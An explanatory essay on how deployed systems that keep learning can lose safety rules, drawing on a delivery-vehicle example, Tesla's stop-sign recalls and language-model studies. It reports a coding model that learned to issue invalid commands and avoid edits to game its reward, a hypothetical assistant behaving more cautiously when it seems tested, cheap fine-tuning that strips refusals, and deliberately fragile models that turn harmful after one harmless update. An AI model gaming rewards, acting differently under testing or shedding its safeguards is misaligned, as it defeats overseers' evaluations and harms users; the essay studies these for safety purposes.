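# Continual learning after deployment: how a system can keep learning from observation without breaking its safety rules

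## What changes when a deployed system keeps learning

Continual learning is learning that happens after a system's release and changes how the system behaves later, whether through new weights or stored memories. (Weights are the numbers, often billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a neural network responds to an input.) Most AI products do little of this. Their developers train a model, freeze its weights, evaluate the frozen copy and release it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that the freezing step is easy to overlook, although the other steps depend on it. Because a frozen system's learned parts do not change between releases, people use the same copy that evaluators tested, and the results hold until the developer releases another version.

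A frozen system, however, becomes outdated. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, call the usual practice "train-then-fix" and give four reasons why it falls behind. A system's own actions change its surroundings, the surroundings also change on their own, the people in charge revise their goals, and the system encounters situations that training never covered. Their argument applies to reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from a reward signal, and only where that signal is still available after release. They also concede that some systems have nothing left to learn, such as a checkers program that has already solved the game.

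Factories face the same problem. Feuerriegel (2026), in *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, studied five years of Bosch maintenance data covering 25 product configurations. The prediction models had to learn each new configuration without getting worse on older ones still in production. The machines generate so much data that keeping all of it and retraining from scratch is often infeasible. Continual learning methods reduced cost-related indicators by more than 40% compared with the alternatives. Savings of that size will make developers want their systems to learn in use, including systems that must follow safety rules.

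### A delivery vehicle at a stop sign

A developer might train a delivery vehicle to stop fully at every stop sign, then have it keep learning from the traffic around it after release. Its cameras record how people merge, give way and squeeze past double-parked vans, and later training uses those records. This is learning from observation, which means learning how to act by watching others live or using records of what they did. Most of what the vehicle learns this way is useful, but some of the drivers in its records roll through stop signs.

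The full stop is a safety rule, meaning a requirement on behaviour that a developer, an operator or the law has set and that learning is not meant to change. The developer changes the rule if the traffic code changes, but not because of what other drivers do. A violation is an action that breaks a safety rule in a situation where the rule applies and no exception does. Determining whether the rule applies and whether there is an exception causes much of the practical difficulty. For example, a driver whom a police officer waves through a junction has not committed a violation, but on camera the car's motion may look just like a rolling stop.

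An autonomy boundary limits what a system may do, or change about itself, without human approval. The delivery vehicle might be allowed to revise its estimate of how long parking takes on a given street on its own, but need an engineer's approval for any change to how it enters a junction.

A hard rule must never be broken, while a soft rule limits the average rate of violations. Let c(t) equal 1 if the vehicle breaks the rule at its t-th stop sign and 0 if it does not. A hard rule requires c(t) = 0 at every sign, and a soft rule requires the average of c(t) over many signs to stay at or below some limit d. If d were one in a thousand, a fleet that passed 200,000 stop signs a day could roll through 200 of them daily and still comply. A soft rule is therefore inappropriate for stop signs, but it is sensible for harsh braking or late deliveries, where an occasional lapse does little harm and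 a ban would make the vehicle useless. Soft rules are also easier for training algorithms to handle, because only a soft rule allows slightly more violations in exchange for slightly more reward.

The vehicle can start breaking its rule in two ways. It can copy violations. The records include people rolling through stop signs, and training rewards the vehicle for acting as people do, so it learns the local habit instead of the full stop. It can also forget the rule while learning something else. Suppose the operator sends it for a winter to an industrial estate with no stop signs, where it learns to handle loading bays and icy ramps. It sees no violations to copy there, but training on ramps adjusts the same weights that produce the full stop, so in spring the vehicle may stop less reliably than before. This loss of earlier learned behaviour when a network trains on something new is called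 catastrophic forgetting.

Forgetting is still a more serious problem in some systems than in others. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a 2025 keynote updated in 2026, Chan considers it less of an issue than it used to be. Large models have more capacity and less interference between tasks, and developers can mix old training data back in or train only a small set of added weights. The Oxford initiative stresses that the weights that hold safety behaviour are not separate from the rest. Both can be true, since a model may keep its general skill and still lose a rule it rarely applies.

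The two failures need different fixes. Deleting every rolling stop from the records guards against copying, but not against forgetting full stops during a winter of icy ramps. Replaying old examples of full stops guards against forgetting, but if the new records still contain rolling stops, the vehicle trains on contradictory examples.

### Four designs

Developers have four main ways to let a released system go on learning.

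| Design | What changes | Who can inspect it | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining in batches from fleet data | The weights, in one new version for the whole fleet | The developer, and outside testers with access, before release | Reinstall the previous version |
| Frequent weight updates from live use | The weights, as often as several times a day | The developer, mostly through automatic tests | Return to an earlier saved copy; no reliable method removes a single lesson |
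| Stored text memories | Files that the model reads in later sessions; the weights stay fixed | Anyone with access to the files | Edit or delete the entry, or restore an older file |
| Learning within a single session | Only the text the model is currently working from | Whoever can read the session | End the session |

**Batch retraining** is the closest to the ordinary cycle. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI for robots and other machines, describes the process. Machines in the field log their successes, failures, human takeovers and recoveries. The developer looks for gaps in what the system can do, collects data to address them, trains an update offline, validates it and releases it only if it passes. The system is frozen between releases, so each round of tests applies to the version in use. The weak point is the data. If the fleet's records include a thousand rolling stops, the next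 version can learn to make them from a batch as easily as from a live stream. Companies have long retrained systems periodically, and suppliers also sell continual learning as a feature. Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports one such feature from the machine-vision company MVTec, for production lines that keep changing.

**Frequent weight updates** are also in commercial use, though in few places. The best-documented case is Cursor, which makes programming tools. Its Tab model predicts a programmer's next edit. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, who described the system for the company, report that it handles more than 400 million requests a day. Each suggestion that a programmer accepts or rejects becomes training data. Behdin and colleagues report that it takes an hour and a half to two hours to go from a release to fresh data, and that the model came to show 21% fewer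 suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

Cursor later extended the method to Composer, a model that carries out whole coding tasks. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes a cycle of about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens (fragments of text) from users' sessions, converts users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the model's weights, and runs the updated model through its test suites. Cursor deploys the update if the tests show no significant regression. These tests are a simple update gate, a set of tests an update must pass before it can affect the deployed system's behaviour.

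The ride-hailing company Lyft has matched drivers to riders since 2021 with an algorithm that updates itself from live results. Behdin and colleagues credit it with more than $30 million in extra annual revenue. They also quote its developers as saying that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", which is why Lyft ran long experiments before rolling it out globally.

Wilf-Townsend (2025), in *When AI Models Can Continually Learn*, found that no laboratory had released a large general-purpose language model that updates itself through everyday use. The Oxford initiative said much the same in January 2026, and it still appears to be true in late 2026. Composer comes nearest, but it is a specialised product whose users provide an unusually clear signal, which is whether the code stays in the project.

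The general-purpose products do have **stored text memory**. In Claude Code, a programming agent, every session starts with an empty context window (the text a model can take into account at once). Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project* describes two kinds of file that carry knowledge between sessions: instructions the user writes, and notes the model writes from the user's corrections and preferences. Anthropic also offers memory to companies that build their own agents. *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes these memories as files with a log showing which agent and session each came from. Developers can restore earlier versions or redact content.

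Anthropic has had a feature called "dreaming" in research preview since May 2026. Its *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes dreaming as a scheduled process that reviews past sessions, looks for patterns and reorganises what the agents remember. According to The Decoder's *Claude's new "Dreaming" feature is designed to let AI agents learn*, the process reads an existing memory store and up to 100 sessions, then writes a new store without duplicates or stale entries and leaves the old one unchanged.

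The Oxford initiative does not count any of this as continual learning, because it reserves the term for changes to weights. The distinction is useful for repair but matters less for the safety rule. A vehicle that reads "drivers on this street do not stop" before each shift may roll through the stop sign, just as one whose weights have changed may. Memories are also not the only way a system can change without new weights. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026), a survey of agent safety, counts changes to prompt templates, tool descriptions and document collections as learning, and recommends version control for all of them.

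**Learning within a session** happens in every commercial language model. The user gives an example or a correction, and the model follows it until the conversation ends, when the effect disappears. This is the mildest of the designs, but it still carries risk. *Continual Learning Bench*, a test of whether language-model systems improve with experience in six fields from software to disease forecasting, found that agents often overfit to what they had just observed. The delivery vehicle might likewise see three cars roll through one stop sign and treat that as local custom for the rest of its shift. The custom would last beyond the shift if a process like dreaming wrote it into a memory file, and it would enter the model's weights if the developer later trained on the resulting trips.

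### How far, how readable and how widely shared

Designs of the same type can still differ a great deal in risk. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, an essay on language-model agents, distinguishes three properties that each vary by degree.

Updates may be bounded or unbounded. An unbounded learner can move arbitrarily far from its approved version, which is the version the developer tested and released. Drift is the measured difference in behaviour between the current and approved versions. Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, give an example of a strict bound. Compressed language models often store each weight as one of sixteen codes plus a shared scale, so an interval of values rounds to the same code. Their method adds new facts by changing each weight only within its interval. Rounding the updated weights gives back the released file exactly,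 and subtracting the update restores the original model.

Even a tight limit on weights does not limit behaviour, however. In one series of six updates, the model's score on HellaSwag, a test of common-sense sentence completion, fell by 8.2 points after the first update. When the researchers took an update whose training had already gone wrong and forced its weights into the permitted intervals, the model was still useless. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, was 2.1 million, while a working model scores in the tens. Liu and colleagues therefore do not claim that tests of the released model carry over to the updated one, but their bound does guarantee that the released model can be restored.

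Updates may also be legible or opaque. A person can read a memory file, find the sentence about drivers who do not stop and delete it. The Oxford initiative compares removing the same lesson from a model's weights to brain surgery that nobody yet knows how to do reliably. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a companion essay to the one on safety and alignment, therefore recommends steering the field toward designs that people can read and edit. It adds that a clean choice is unlikely, because text suits some lessons and weights suit others. But anyone, or any agent with the right permissions, can copy a text file, so a bad lesson in text can spread further than one in a model's weights. Reading a memory also does not reveal how the model will act on it in a situation that the memory does not mention.

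The effects of continual learning also depend on which vehicles receive an update. If the whole fleet shares what each vehicle learns, a bad lesson from a single junction can spoil the behaviour of every vehicle, but the developer has only one version to test. If each vehicle learns separately, a bad lesson affects only that vehicle, but there are many more versions to test. Wilf-Townsend expects that individual learning would produce at least as many models as users, which would badly strain any regulation that treats a model as one identifiable product. Chan imagines every Fortune 500 company running its own model and updating it every minute, which would produce 720,000 new versions a day. Anthropic's memory stores allow a compromise in which the whole organisation shares a read-only store and individual users have separate stores that the agent may write to. A fleet operator could similarly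 keep the stop-sign rule in a shared part that no vehicle can change.

### Why an evaluation expires

The Oxford initiative argues that a safety report on model M is informative because the model in service is the one the evaluator tested. If the model keeps learning after deployment, people use M′, then M″, and so on, while the report still describes M. The evidence of safety is then about a different model from the one in use, though the argument does not claim that the newer model is dangerous.

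The initiative describes a hypothetical coding assistant that learns from its users and changes in unsafe ways even though nobody attacks it. It gets better at exploiting software flaws by discussing them with security researchers. Users, most of them with honest reasons, object when it refuses a request, and because it learns from their satisfaction, it gradually refuses less. It may also come to behave more cautiously when a conversation resembles a test.

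Those cases are thought experiments, but Cursor has seen real ones while training Composer. The training process at first discarded examples in which Composer issued an invalid command, so Composer received no penalty when a failed task ended in one. It learned to issue invalid commands on tasks it was likely to fail. At another point, it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because the reward didn't penalize it for code it hadn't written, and the share of responses with edits began to fall sharply. Jackson and colleagues caught the second problem by monitoring the live system, and corrected the training in both cases. They point out that real users expose such exploits sooner than a simulated benchmark would. But tests of an earlier copy could not have found habits the model acquired afterwards.

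Chan sees two obstacles to retesting a system after every update. First, current evaluation methods are too expensive to run continually, as is the reinforcement learning that developers use to instil good behaviour. Second, a model may adapt to tests it takes repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into its training. Cursor's five-hour cycle shows that automatic tests can keep up with updates to a fairly narrow product, but expert probing that takes weeks probably could not. Liu and colleagues name "loss of certification", rather than computing time, as the main drawback of learning in deployment, because benchmark reports, adversarial reviews, integration tests and outside approvals all refer to one particular model file.

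An evaluation loses value gradually as a system drifts, and it may keep most of its value if the drift is small and well measured. The Oxford initiative suggests setting limits on drift and evaluating a system again when it crosses them. Someone has to measure the drift to apply these limits, and a list of releases cannot replace that measurement. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed one deployed agent over time and found that its performance also changed outside the recorded releases.

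## Why a system that imitates people picks up their violations

The simplest way to train the delivery vehicle on its records of other drivers is behavioural cloning. A network learns to predict what a person would do in each situation, and the vehicle then acts on the prediction. The developer turns every record into a pair: a situation x, such as the last few seconds of camera images, and the action y that the driver took next. Training adjusts the network's weights, written θ, to maximise

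L(θ) = Σ log π_θ(y_i | x_i)

where π_θ(y | x) is the probability that the network gives to action y in situation x, and the sum runs over all the recorded pairs. The formula has no term for the law or for the developer's rules. If drivers in the records rolled through a stop sign, a network scores better by predicting that they would.

### The arithmetic of copying

Suppose the records contain N approaches to stop signs that all look alike to the network, and drivers rolled through in k of them. If the network gives rolling a probability of p, its score on these records is

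k log p + (N − k) log(1 − p)

The slope of this expression is k/p − (N − k)/(1 − p), which is zero only where p = k/N. The best-scoring network therefore makes rolling stops at the same rate as the drivers, which is 80% if they made 800 in 1,000 approaches.

A vehicle that kept its rule would score badly on this measure. Using natural logarithms, a network that stops fully 99% of the time scores −3.69 per record on average, while one that rolls 80% of the time scores −0.50. A network that never rolled would score minus infinity, because it would have given zero probability to rolling stops that happened. More data of the same kind doesn't help, since it only makes the estimate that drivers roll 80% of the time more precise.

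The network matches people's behaviour separately in each kind of situation it can distinguish. If drivers stop when a pedestrian is waiting and roll through when the junction is empty, it can learn that pattern. It averages over situations it can't distinguish, and it also averages over drivers. For example, if one driver in five always stops at stop signs and the rest never do, the records can look the same as if every driver stopped a fifth of the time, and the cloned vehicle rolls through 80% of signs in either case.

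All this assumes that the vehicle picks its actions at random, in proportion to their predicted probabilities. A developer who doesn't want random behavior would usually have the car take the most likely action every time. That would reduce a 20% violation rate to zero, but it makes things worse where most drivers break the rule. At a stop sign where rolling through has a probability of 0.8, the car's violation rate would rise from 80% to 100%.

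One intermediate setting squares both probabilities and rescales them to add up to one, which turns 80% into 94%. A language model does this at a sampling temperature of 0.5. A network that outputs a speed and is trained to minimise the squared error learns the average speed. If 80% of drivers cross the line at 4 mph and the others stop, the average is 3.2 mph, so the vehicle would roll through every sign at a speed that none of the drivers chose.

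### Drift over repeated updates

The delivery vehicle doesn't start from nothing. Its developer trained it to stop, and the question is how long that training lasts once updates begin. A simple model treats each update as moving the vehicle a fixed fraction a of the way from its current behaviour to the behaviour it observes. Let c_n be its compliance after n updates, meaning the share of stop signs at which it stops fully, and let c_obs be the compliance of the drivers in the records. Then

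c_(n+1) = (1 − a) c_n + a c_obs

Each update multiplies the gap between the vehicle and the drivers by 1 − a, which gives

c_n = c_obs + (c_0 − c_obs)(1 − a)^n

For example, a vehicle might start with a compliance rate of 0.99 and watch drivers who stop 20% of the time. If each update moves its rate 5% of the way toward theirs, its compliance after 10 updates is 0.20 + 0.79 × 0.95^10, or about 0.67. After 50 updates it is about 0.26. The table compares this case with two attempts to slow or limit the drift.

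| Observed compliance | Fraction moved per update | After 10 updates | After 50 | After 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.67 | 0.26 | 0.20 |
| 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 0.26 |
| 0.90, after filtering the records | 0.05 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 0.90 |

Slower learning delays the loss but doesn't change its final size. Filtering out most of the violations reduces the loss, but the vehicle still settles at 0.90, down from 0.99 at release. The calendar time depends on how often the system is updated. On a five-hour cycle like the one Cursor runs for its coding model, 50 updates take less than eleven days, while a developer who retrains once a month would need more than four years.

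This is a simplified model. Real training doesn't move behaviour by a constant fraction. A network might follow its rule through many updates and then quickly stop, or it might keep following the rule on familiar streets but not elsewhere. The model also assumes that nothing pulls the vehicle back towards the rule. It still shows that a developer who adds no such pull should expect the vehicle to end up behaving much like the drivers it watches, however good it was at the start.

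### Errors that compound

A cloned vehicle also makes ordinary mistakes, and they can multiply even when every driver in the records obeyed the law. Its training covers the situations that people got into. Once the vehicle makes a mistake that people rarely make, such as drifting half a metre too far to the left, it is in a situation with few examples in the records. That makes another mistake more likely, which takes it further from the situations it was trained on.

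Suppose it errs with probability ε at each step while it is in familiar situations, and a trip has T steps. If every mistake were isolated, the expected number would be εT. In the worst case, one mistake leaves the vehicle lost for the rest of the trip. The chance that the first mistake comes at any particular step is at most ε, and it can spoil all the steps that remain, so the expected total can reach about

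ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2

With ε at one in a thousand and a trip of 100 steps, isolated mistakes would average 0.1 per trip, and compounding ones could average about five. Ross and Bagnell proved more generally, in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), that the number of extra mistakes an imitator makes can, in the worst case, grow with the square of the length of the task. A vehicle that can recover from small mistakes makes far fewer.

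Copying a violation can also lead a system into situations that few of its records show. A person who rolls through a stop sign has often looked both ways first, but the delivery vehicle's outward-facing cameras record how the other car moved and not where its driver looked, so the vehicle can learn to roll through without checking. If a cyclist then appears while the vehicle is already over the line, it has few examples of how to respond. Some methods let a system ask a person for help in unfamiliar situations, but rolling through a stop sign is very familiar to the vehicle, so it may never ask.

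### When the traffic includes other machines

The drift formula holds the compliance of the observed drivers fixed. Once fleets become common, some of the cars a vehicle watches will run the same software. Let m be their share of the traffic and h the compliance of human drivers. Observed compliance is then (1 − m)h + m c_n, and each update multiplies the gap between fleet and human compliance by 1 − a(1 − m).

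While the fleet still obeys the rule, learning partly from its own driving slows the drift. If fleet vehicles make up half the traffic, compliance after 50 updates is 0.42 instead of 0.26. The fleet still ends up at the human rate, though, as long as the records include any people. It also recovers more slowly. If the police began to enforce stop signs and people changed their habits, the fleet would still be learning partly from its own old habits.

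The loop does more harm when vehicles take the most likely action. In a town where 55% of people stop fully, a system that learned only from them would always stop. But if a third of the traffic is an older fleet that always rolls, only about 37% of the cars on the road stop. The earlier machines have made rolling the most likely action, so the new system never stops. A developer can avoid this by keeping automated vehicles out of the training records, if it can recognise them on camera.

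### Tesla's stop signs

Imitation explains only part of Tesla's long public record at stop signs, which begins with a violation that engineers wrote into the software. On 20 October 2020 Tesla sent its first "rolling stop" function to customers testing Full Self-Driving (FSD), its driver-assistance software, which a person must supervise at all times. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022) lists seven conditions for a rolling stop. The driver had to have enabled the function, the junction had to be an all-way stop, and the car had to be moving at less than 5.6 mph. The car also had to detect no relevant moving cars near the junction and no relevant pedestrians or cyclists. Visibility had to be sufficient, and every road into the junction had to have a speed limit of 30 mph or less. If any condition failed, the car came to a complete stop.

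Tesla met the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety regulator, twice in January 2022 to discuss the function. On 20 January, Tesla decided to recall 53,822 vehicles, and it disabled the function through a software update. It knew of no crashes or injuries. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said there had been no safety issue because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only if the view was clear and there were no cars or pedestrians. The behaviour did not require imitation, and Tesla could switch it off because it was a separate function.

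A second recall a year later covered 362,758 vehicles. NHTSA had raised concerns about four kinds of manoeuvre, including how long the car stayed still at some stop signs, particularly when nobody else was at the junction. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23V-085* (2023) describes the problem as a possible breach of "local traffic laws or customs". Tesla did not agree with the agency's analysis but issued the recall voluntarily. It had found 18 warranty claims that might be related, and no injuries.

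By then Tesla was replacing its hand-written driving code with a network trained on video from customers' cars. Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, quoted in Greenspun (2023), describes how the company tried to avoid copying average drivers. By early 2023 the project had analysed 10 million frames of video. Human labellers graded how people had handled each situation, and Musk told them to look for what "a five-star Uber driver would do". Shroff, a Tesla engineer, said the company used data from people only when they had handled a situation well.

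This kind of selection removes only the driving that graders count as bad, which may not include rolling stops. A passenger may well give five stars to a driver who rolls gently through an empty junction.

Musk showed the new system, FSD version 12, in a live video from Palo Alto in August 2023. Kothari (2023) reports in *Key Takeaways From Tesla CEO Elon Musk's FSD V12 Test Drive* that version 12 had almost none of the 300,000 lines of driving code in version 11, and no line that told the car to stop at a stop sign. At one junction the car slowed for a stop sign and drove over the painted marking without halting. Ashok Elluswamy, who led the software team, said Tesla's data showed that only 0.5% of people stop at stop signs. Musk said Tesla had trained the system specifically to obey stop signs because regulators insisted on it.

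Tesla came close to stating this problem directly. It trained a system on human driving, found that almost nobody in the data followed the rule, and had to add the rule by other means. Even then, the car drove over the line during its own demonstration.

In Notebookcheck's *Elon Musk takes FSD Beta V12 on 45-minute rush hour demo*, Musk first puts the figure at 5% and his colleague corrects him. The 0.5% refers to drivers who come to a complete stop at *all* stop signs, so the share of individual approaches that end in a full stop could be much higher. If 0.5% does describe individual approaches, the drift model with a = 0.05 takes a vehicle's probability of stopping fully from 0.99 to 0.59 after 10 updates and to 0.08 after 50. At that rate, correcting the data by weighting so that a cloned system stops fully 99% of the time would require training to count each full stop about 19,700 times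 as heavily as each rolling stop. Kothari's account does not describe how Tesla made the correction.

### What the federal files establish

NHTSA opened a broader investigation, PE25012, on 7 October 2025. NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers an estimated 2.88 million vehicles and begins with 58 incidents, including 14 crashes that injured 23 people. Most of the reports describe cars that ran red lights or moved into oncoming lanes, rather than stop-sign violations.

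NHTSA has not attributed these violations to imitation. Some of the details fit other explanations at least as well, though they don't rule imitation out. In some of the red-light incidents, the car came to a complete stop and then drove into the junction while the light was still red, which is not a common human habit and could come from misreading the signal. Several incidents happened at one junction in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action, which suggests that something about the junction contributed.

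NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), a letter sent to Tesla on 3 December, counts 62 complaints, 14 crash reports filed under a federal reporting order and 4 media reports. In it, the agency asks Tesla for the causal factors and failure mechanisms, every relevant test, and every relevant software change with the reason for it. The answers could help show whether the system copied a habit or misread a traffic light. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for PE25012-01* (2026), dated 20 March, gave Tesla until 17 April to finish supplying data and explanations for individual incidents.

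A fatal crash at a stop sign has come to light since the investigation opened. Lambert (2026), in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man*, matched a police account to data Tesla had filed with the government. On 6 July 2025, a 2019 Model 3 failed to stop at a sign in Buena Vista Township, New Jersey, and hit a car that was turning left, killing its 82-year-old driver. Tesla's filing lists the driver-assistance system as "Verified Engaged", which under the reporting rule means it was active within 30 seconds of the impact. Lambert's headline doesn't specify whether the system was FSD or Autopilot, Tesla's more basic product. The filing also doesn't establish why the car failed to stop. A system can run a stop sign because it has learned to roll through them, because it failed to see the sign, or because it has no function for stop signs.

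NHTSA opened the newest file, DP26010, on 9 October 2026, after receiving a petition on 23 September alleging that Tesla's driverless taxis exceed the speed limit in active school zones. NHTSA's *Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026) lists four incidents, no crashes and an estimated 1,000 vehicles. Three of the incidents come from social media videos the petitioner supplied. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA weighs probe into claims Tesla Robotaxis speed in school zones*, suspects that the estimate counts registered vehicles, many of which are not yet carrying passengers.

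The petition is a request for an investigation, and NHTSA had not decided whether to grant it when Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) appeared on 13 October. Lambert estimates that the agency has until about 21 January 2027 to decide. A system could learn to speed from people, but it could also speed because it misreads a sign or doesn't know when a school zone is active. Claims Journal links to a Belgian safety group's finding that Tesla's supervised system often misreads speed limits. NHTSA has not attributed the alleged speeding to imitation either.

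Tesla's account of the 2023 system is good evidence that training on human driving produces rolling stops unless the developer intervenes. The later violations show that cars with learned driving software break traffic rules on public roads, but they don't show why. A developer who finds a violation has to work out its cause before choosing a fix, because cleaner training records won't prevent violations caused by a camera misreading a red light.

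### Tay and the choice of teachers

Most people in driving records are just driving to work, but a system that learns in public may also meet people who want to teach it something bad. On 23 March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to pick up language from the people who talked to it. Within a day Tay was posting racist and antisemitic messages, and Microsoft took it offline.

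Peter Lee, a vice president at Microsoft Research, wrote in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) that a group of users had coordinated an attack on a weakness the company had overlooked. Microsoft had built filters and run user studies before releasing Tay. Its earlier chatbot XiaoIce already had about 40 million users in China, which had encouraged the company to try the idea elsewhere.

Users could make Tay repeat a sentence by asking, and Lee's account doesn't separate those repetitions from what the chatbot had learned, so Tay is not a pure case of learned behaviour. But it does show that c_obs, which the formula above treats as a property of a population, depends on who supplies the examples. A small group that posts constantly can produce most of what a system observes. Studies with cooperative users could not have measured this, because the attackers arrived after the release.

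### Whether some violations are worth copying

Some people think a system should sometimes depart from the written rule. Musk defended the rolling stop on the grounds that rolling through at 2 mph, with a clear view and nobody near, is only slightly less safe than stopping. Crossing a solid centre line to get round a double-parked van is plainly sensible, and a delivery vehicle that never did so could block the street all morning. Predictability also matters, because a driver who expects the car ahead to roll may run into it if it stops dead. On this view, human driving contains practical knowledge that the traffic code leaves out, and a system that discards every technical violation loses some of it.

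The argument is right about the van but weaker about the stop sign, because a rolling stop is only as safe as the vehicle's perception. Tesla's conditions required that the car detect no relevant pedestrians, but the car can miss someone who is there. A full stop gives the car and everyone else more time when detection has failed, and a system that has missed a child has no signal that it needs the extra time.

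Driving records are also a poor guide to rare harms. Suppose that one rolling stop in a million ends in a collision. A developer with 100,000 recorded rolling stops then has about a 90% chance of seeing no collisions. Graders who judge each clip by its outcome will approve nearly all of them. But a fleet that makes 200,000 rolling stops a day would have a collision about every five days.

A developer can allow sensible departures by writing them down as exceptions instead of having the system learn them by imitation, though the vehicle still needs a way to recognise when an exception applies. Tesla's 2020 function was a written exception. It had seven stated conditions and a speed limit, so NHTSA could examine what the cars would do and object to it, and Tesla agreed to withdraw the function ten days after its first meeting with the agency. A cloned system that rolls through stop signs has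 no list of conditions for a regulator to read. Its developer would have to find out by experiment when it rolls, and repeat the experiment after each update.

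## How further training and stored memories wear down a language model's rules

A system can lose its rules by copying violations, but it can also lose them while learning something unrelated. Researchers have studied the second problem closely in language models, where the rule is often to refuse certain requests, such as writing malware or explaining how to build a bomb.

### Losing a rule without seeing it broken

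Developers adapt a finished language model through fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. Each example contains standing instructions (the system prompt), a user's message and the answer the developer wants. Training makes the model more likely to give those answers, just as behavioural cloning makes a driving model more likely to repeat the recorded driving.

Nothing in this objective protects what the model learned earlier. If the new examples are all recipes, training favours any change that makes the model write better recipes, regardless of how that change affects its answer about bombs.

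Let L(θ) be the loss (a measure of error) on the new task when the model's weights are θ, and S(θ) the loss on a set of safety tests that the training never uses. One training step changes the weights by −α∇L, where ∇L is the direction in which L rises fastest and α is the step size. The effect on S is roughly

ΔS ≈ −α ∇S · ∇L

If the two gradients point the same way, learning the task also makes the model safer. If they are at right angles, safety changes little, and if they conflict, each step makes the model less safe. The developer doesn't control which of these happens, because S is not part of what training minimises. Every example in a set of ordinary requests with helpful answers shows the model complying, so training on that set may well make the model more compliant in general.

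*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) was an early demonstration that further training can weaken a model's refusals. The team fine-tuned Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, then gave them 330 harmful instructions and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning on ten harmful examples, which cost less than $0.20, made GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with nearly any harmful instruction. Ten examples that had no harmful content but trained the model to put obedience first had much the same effect. Ordinary instruction data, such as the public Alpaca and Dolly datasets, also weakened the refusals, though less.

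Qi and colleagues offer two explanations for the damage from ordinary data. Training may overwrite the refusals, which would be catastrophic forgetting, or it may upset a balance between being helpful and harmless. Both models are long out of date, but later studies have found the same erosion in newer ones. A filter for harmful content would let all ten obedience examples through, which makes them a particular problem for a system that learns in use.

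### What a test before an update can show

Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026) proved in *Hair-Trigger Alignment* that testers cannot use a model's answers alone to predict how well its rules will survive an update, however many questions they ask. The paper defines a model as aligned if it gives none of the answers on a list of forbidden question-and-answer pairs. An aligned model is not necessarily robustly aligned, which requires that it still give none of those answers after one training step, of any size, on a given set of data.

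The proof uses the fact that two models can give identical answers and still respond differently to training. For example, a tiny model with two weights might output w₁ × w₂ × x. It outputs x whether the weights are 1 and 1 or 10 and 0.1, so nobody who sees only the outputs can tell the two versions apart. Training changes each weight in proportion to the other. Suppose a training example lowers each weight by 0.01 times the other. In the first version, both weights fall to 0.99, and the output falls to about 0.98x. In the second, the weight of 0.1 falls by 0.01 × 10, to zero, so the model now outputs zero for every x.

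Bakman and colleagues do the same with whole layers. They multiply one layer by a matrix A and the next by its inverse. The two matrices cancel in the model's output but still affect how a training step changes the model. If the network has enough spare weights, they can choose A so that a single training step on harmless data makes the model give a forbidden answer of their choice. The number of forbidden answers a model can hide this way can grow in proportion to its number of hidden weights.

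They also built fragile language models by a different method. They trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to answer safely with their current weights, but harmfully with the weights that one training step on 32 harmless Alpaca examples would produce. The table gives the percentage of safe answers to AdvBench, a set of 500 harmful instructions, before and after one training step on different harmless data.

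| Model | Before | After Alpaca | After Dolly | After maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Llama | 97.5 | 97.3 | 98.7 | 97.5 |
| Fragile Llama | 95.4 | 8.5 | 22.3 | 92.3 |
| Ordinary Mistral | 85.2 | 80.9 | 78.8 | 78.6 |
| Fragile Mistral | 94.8 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 85.3 |

Before the update, the fragile models looked about as safe as the ordinary ones, and the fragile Mistral looked safer. The maths problems triggered much less of the hidden behaviour, probably because they differ so much from the data used to build the fragile models. An attempt to build fragile models around a step ten times smaller failed.

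Bakman and colleagues built in the fragility deliberately and don't claim that ordinary training produces it. They describe the ordinary models as stable. That fits Llama better than Mistral, which gave about 33 more unsafe answers per 500 requests after one step on maths problems. A real update takes many steps. The developer therefore has to test the updated weights directly. Developers who build on someone else's model have an extra reason to test, since they may not know how it was trained.

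### Four ways an agent changes itself

Qi and colleagues chose their training data, but an agent that learns in use generates much of its own. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, published at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) tested how this affects safety in agents that update their weights, accumulate memories, collect tools or reorganise their workflow (the sequence of steps and model calls that produces an answer). The table shows the main before-and-after results and the effects of the remedies they tried.

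| What changed | Agent and model | Measure | Before | After | With remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Absolute-Zero, Qwen2.5-7B | Safe answers | above 62.75% | 59.5% | 62.75% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malware requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% | 66.9% |
| Memory | SE-Agent, Qwen3-Coder-480B | Malware requests that succeeded | 0.6% | 20.6% | 13.1% |
| Memory | Advice and service agents, seven models | Unsafe actions | 0% | 71.8% | 51.4% |
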